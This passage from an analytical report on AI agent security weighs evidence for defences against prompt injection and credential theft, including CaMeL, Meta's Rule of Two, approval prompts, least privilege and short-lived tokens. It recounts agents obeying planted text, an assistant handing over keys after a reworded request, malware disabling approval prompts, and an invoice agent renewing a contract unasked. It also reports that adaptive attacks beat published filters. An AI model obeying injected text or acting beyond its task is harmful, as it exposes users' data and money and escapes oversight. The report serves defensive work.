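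But hidden attacks cannot explain the whole gap. Large thefts of data or money tend to attract investigators even when nobody knows the cause at first. In the Drift and Nx cases, investigators traced the damage to stolen tokens and ordinary malicious code. If planted text had been causing losses on that scale, investigators would probably have traced some of them to an agent by now. Small thefts could have escaped notice much more easily, and nobody has a sound way to estimate their number.

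The commercial interests of security companies affect how they describe attacks more than how many attacks occur. Unit 42 wrote of active weaponisation but confirmed no successful theft, in an article that also promotes its parent company's products. Sublime criticises frightening headlines but also advertises that its own product caught both emails it showed. Google sells agents as well as security, so it has reasons both to warn about attacks and to reassure customers. Cline called the impact of its compromise low, referring to what the intruder did with the token. Bargury, whose company protects agents, objected that the severity was "as high as it gets", referring to what someone else could have done with the token.

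## Which protections the cases support

Researchers have run controlled tests on models trained to resist prompt injection, on filters, and on CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text from choosing an agent's actions. The evidence for most other measures, such as approval prompts, narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, comes from attacks where their presence or absence affected the outcome. Some measures are supported only by reasoning.

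### Refusals and training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions that arrive inside a document. Refusals matter most when the person running the agent lies to it or malware starts it, because the request then comes through the channel from which the model is supposed to take instructions. Refusals worked some of the time. Claude refused in about a quarter of its interactions with the Nx malware, and Cursor refused to hand over keys until Simakov reworded her ticket. Operator complied after one false claim of consent. Stricter refusals would also turn away honest security testers, whose requests look much the same.

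Training against planted text has gone better, at least by developers' own figures, but a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, used automated methods and a contest with more than 500 entrants. Most of these defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

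Eight of the twelve appear below, all of them defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or repetition make the user's real task stand out in the prompt | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter looks for injections | Above 90% |
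| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request shows which tool calls the outside text caused | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the top row and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Two defences against jailbreaks did no better than the rest, with attacks succeeding at least 96% of the time.

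The table does not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one differently. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave themselves a great deal of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filters' confidence scores. A criminal attacking a commercial assistant gets less feedback, but the contest entrants also had limited information and still beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the entrants together succeeded in all of them.

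The study's results show what a convincing test of the training in the newest commercial models would have to include, but not how well that training would hold up, because the trained defences in the study were research methods.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter checks an email or web page before the agent's model reads it. It can help only against planted text, and in these cases some attacks still got through. Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak, and Costello's attacks on ServiceNow worked with its protection switched on. Anthropic's additional safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop helped, but persistent attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

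Filters also raise false alarms. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters they tested could not have caught many of the successful attack texts without blocking far more harmless ones, and that combining several filters did not solve the problem. They still recommend filters as one layer, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers and take few resources to run. Google's findings support this recommendation, since much of the planted text it found on public websites was crude and a filter may well catch it.

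David C warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" injection, and against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He lists marking outside text as one technique that makes injection harder. Given the result for Spotlighting, it probably does so only against attackers who don't adapt.

### Whether injection can be removed

David C regards filters, training and marking as attempts to add a separation between instructions and data that language models lack, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. A designer should assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and should consider what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

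He fears a repeat of what happened with database injection on websites. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many sites and few owners had dealt with the weakness. Better defaults arrived after a decade of breaches.

People who expect system design to contain prompt injection accept most of this. They argue that ordinary software around the model can block the harmful action even when an injection succeeds, and David C himself recommends such designs. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an agent can do within those limits.

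### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes CaMeL, which divides the work differently from an ordinary agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in yesterday's meeting notes and send the client a report. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so a line planted in the notes can change its decision.

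1. One model receives the user's request and never sees the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: open the notes, extract the address, open the report, send the report to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The steps already exist before anyone opens the notes, so text in the notes cannot add another.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the notes to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value.
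4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything derived from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the report to go only to people who already have access to it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The labels are necessary because planted text can still make the second model return the attacker's address. The program would then run unchanged and send the report to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, the term Hardy used for his references. The labels make permission to send depend on the particular report and recipient, whereas an ordinary agent could send anything it can read to anyone.

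On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. (The first version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL.) These figures measure task completion, so they are not comparable with the attack rates in the table. The design lowered task completion by seven percentage points, and it also requires developers to write the policies and run a second model.

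The guarantees hold only if the policies are right and the interpreter has no faults. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that make a program's data flows hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests like "deal with the new tickets", where a support worker wants the tickets to determine what her assistant does next, because CaMeL's design prevents this. Fixing the steps doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, either. In Bargury's demonstration, Copilot gave an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and an employee who believed them could make the payment herself. CaMeL doesn't protect against an operator who lies or an attacker who uses a stolen token.

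Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, but CaMeL was not one of them. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study, so they knew how to attack a defence, but the strongest evidence on CaMeL would come from outsiders who had tried to break it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, offers designers a simpler test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

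- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, which can be a person approving its actions or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers payments and file deletion, which his conditions do not.

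Meta gives several hypothetical examples. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant browses freely, so it runs in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors. An agent's restrictions may also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

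The rule would have flagged EchoLeak, Slack AI and the attack on Comet. In other cases, the result depends on how carefully someone applies the rule. Cline's developers might have concluded that their triage job had only two of the three properties because it could not change Cline's code, but the storage it shared with the publishing job gave it the third.

Rehberger's computer-use experiment suggests that a prompt injection can do harm even when the agent has no access to sensitive data or systems, because criminals can use the hijacked machine to attack other people. Meta, however, describes such an injection as having no meaningful impact.

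Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk. That is a reasonable description of removing a capability, but Meta reports no tests of the rule. It also warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms an action without reading it.

### Human approval

An approval prompt pauses the agent and asks a person to allow its next action. It can interrupt an attack that uses planted text. It can also interrupt an attack by malware, unless the malware can switch the prompts off, as the Nx malware did. The clearest evidence is Simakov's second test, where only the approval step kept her dummy credentials from leaving the computer. The Now Assist attack likewise needed tools that ran without approval.

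Approval prompts take up the user's attention. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares frequent approval requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has a password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until she accepts one. NIST argues by analogy that a user whose agent asks permission all day learns to click "allow" to keep it working, but gives no measurement for agents. Simakov likewise calls approving every step exhausting, and exhausted users turn the prompts off.

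Fewer and better approval prompts may help. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises showing the reviewer what will change, where, and who will receive the data, because she learns little from the name of a familiar service. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a series of actions in advance. Both are recommendations without published results. NIST also notes that an agent can use the channel for approval requests to ask for the user's password, with which it can impersonate her.

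Approval doesn't help when the person approving is the attacker. GTG-1002's operators reviewed Claude's work at every important stage.

### Least privilege and workspace limits

Least privilege reduces the damage from all four routes because it works whether or not anyone has fooled the model. The incidents support it strongly, since excessive permissions helped the attackers in UNC6426's takeover of a company's cloud account, the Amazon Q tampering and the Drift theft.

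A sandbox applies the same idea to the agent's workspace by restricting which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Gemini's folder limits hampered the Nx malware, but Cursor's setting for protecting files outside the project failed in Simakov's test. The strength of a limit therefore depends on what enforces it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that the model cannot override. It has the core of the operating system block access to sensitive files, and it keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. OpenClaw can run its tool calls in separate containers, but users have to switch this on, and its documentation says this is "not a perfect security boundary".

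Every limit also removes something the agent might have used, and a permitted action can still do harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that an agent in a sandbox that allows email can leak data in a plausible email.

In a subtler example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI's answer is to tie permission to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. This goes beyond ordinary least privilege, which grants access to a service such as payments. It also requires someone to define each task precisely enough for software to enforce it, and OpenAI does not report how well that works in practice.

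### Short-lived tokens and fast revocation

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. A stolen token that expires in an hour works for at most an hour, unless the thief can get another. An organisation can also restrict a token to one service or bind it to the program that received it. One binding method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the program to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. NIST says that existing standards support all of these measures, but that companies often choose long-lived keys because they are the fastest way to get an agent running.

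The evidence for revoking tokens comes from real attacks. Mass revocation ended the Drift thefts, according to Google, and disabled nearly all the GitHub tokens leaked through Nx. Revocation must also be fast and accurate. The Drift intruder had twelve days to use the tokens before they were revoked, and Cline's developers deleted the wrong token.

Short-lived credentials offer limited protection. UNC6426 needed only a temporary key to create a lasting administrator role. Drift had to stay connected to its customers for months, so it would have needed a way to renew short-lived tokens. An intruder inside its systems might have stolen the means of renewal too, along with any secret keys stored there.

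OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token may remain valid at another service after a task ends, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. Responders need to do both and then check that nothing continues elsewhere. Neither step protects a user whose agent is following planted text while using a valid token.

### Separate identities for agents

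Many agents act under their user's name. Giving each agent its own identity lets a service apply different rules to it and lets an investigator distinguish its actions from the user's. OpenAI suggests issuing a token for each task, tied to both the agent and the person who started the task. The agent would exchange this token for narrower, short-lived credentials as the work requires. The logs should record the person, the agent, the task, the tool and destination, any approvals, and what changed.

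With such logs, investigators could compare a user's request with the agent's actions, as AppOmni recommends. David C adds that an attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. These are sound inferences from the cases, but no one has published a test of how much sooner investigators with such logs would catch an attack.

The prompt often explains why an agent acted, so logs that include it may contain private messages and documents. OpenAI therefore advises companies to keep references and decisions but limit how much content they store. An agent's identity lets companies enforce narrow permissions and trace misuse, but it does not stop an attacker who wants something the agent is already allowed to do.

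Companies can issue identities to the agents they run, using existing standards such as OAuth. This is harder for public websites because, as NIST points out, they may not be able to tell a customer from an agent she has given her password to. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials for agents that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST says that work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

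### Detection by the model's provider

Anthropic could see the prompts behind GTG-1002's attacks, which the targeted companies could not. A provider can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, close the accounts involved and warn the victims. This oversight is the main protection against operators who deceive the model, because those operators control everything else about the agent.

Anthropic's record shows that detection sometimes works. The company caught GTG-1002 within weeks, but the group had already broken into a few organisations. Anthropic has also banned hundreds of other accounts for malicious cyber activity, but nobody knows how many it missed. Operators are harder to detect when they use stolen keys, as GTG-50029 did, or spread a campaign over many accounts. Attackers who download a model and run it on their own computers avoid this kind of detection altogether.

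Customers lose some privacy under this protection because the provider has to analyse what they ask. Its mistakes affect legitimate security testers, as mistaken refusals do.

### Official guidance in late 2026

Official work has moved faster on tokens than on agents. In September 2026, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, which is the scope that would be needed to address the Drift and Nx thefts.

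NIST's project on agent identity is still at an early stage. In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans a demonstration project. The centre's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, and its scope is not yet settled. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies are to write in place of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order of 29 September. NIST has also begun a series of posts on agent identity. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared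 on 27 October.

A separate NIST project adapts the US government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed versions for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases, but its only draft outline was for predictive AI, a different kind of system. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said government agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of the agents they use.

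NIST has also asked outsiders for their views on agent security more broadly. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. These responses are opinions and don't establish which adaptations work.

The most widely promoted list of risks comes from OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for ranking software weaknesses. Its ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and compromised supply chains. The list also covers poisoned memory, failures that spread between agents, and people who trust an agent too much. OWASP's main principle is "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy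 as a safe, bounded task requires. The accompanying measures, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, are limits on what agents may do, strict checks on input, least privilege and human oversight. Organisations should begin by working out how each risk could arise in their own system.

The list is a sensible agenda, but its announcement overstates the evidence. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, call these risks "the lived experience" of the first organisations to adopt agents. Yet one of their examples, EchoLeak, is an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out, and in another, Amazon Q, a coding error prevented any harm, according to AWS. The entry on identity has no example, and the Drift theft would have been a stronger one than either of these.
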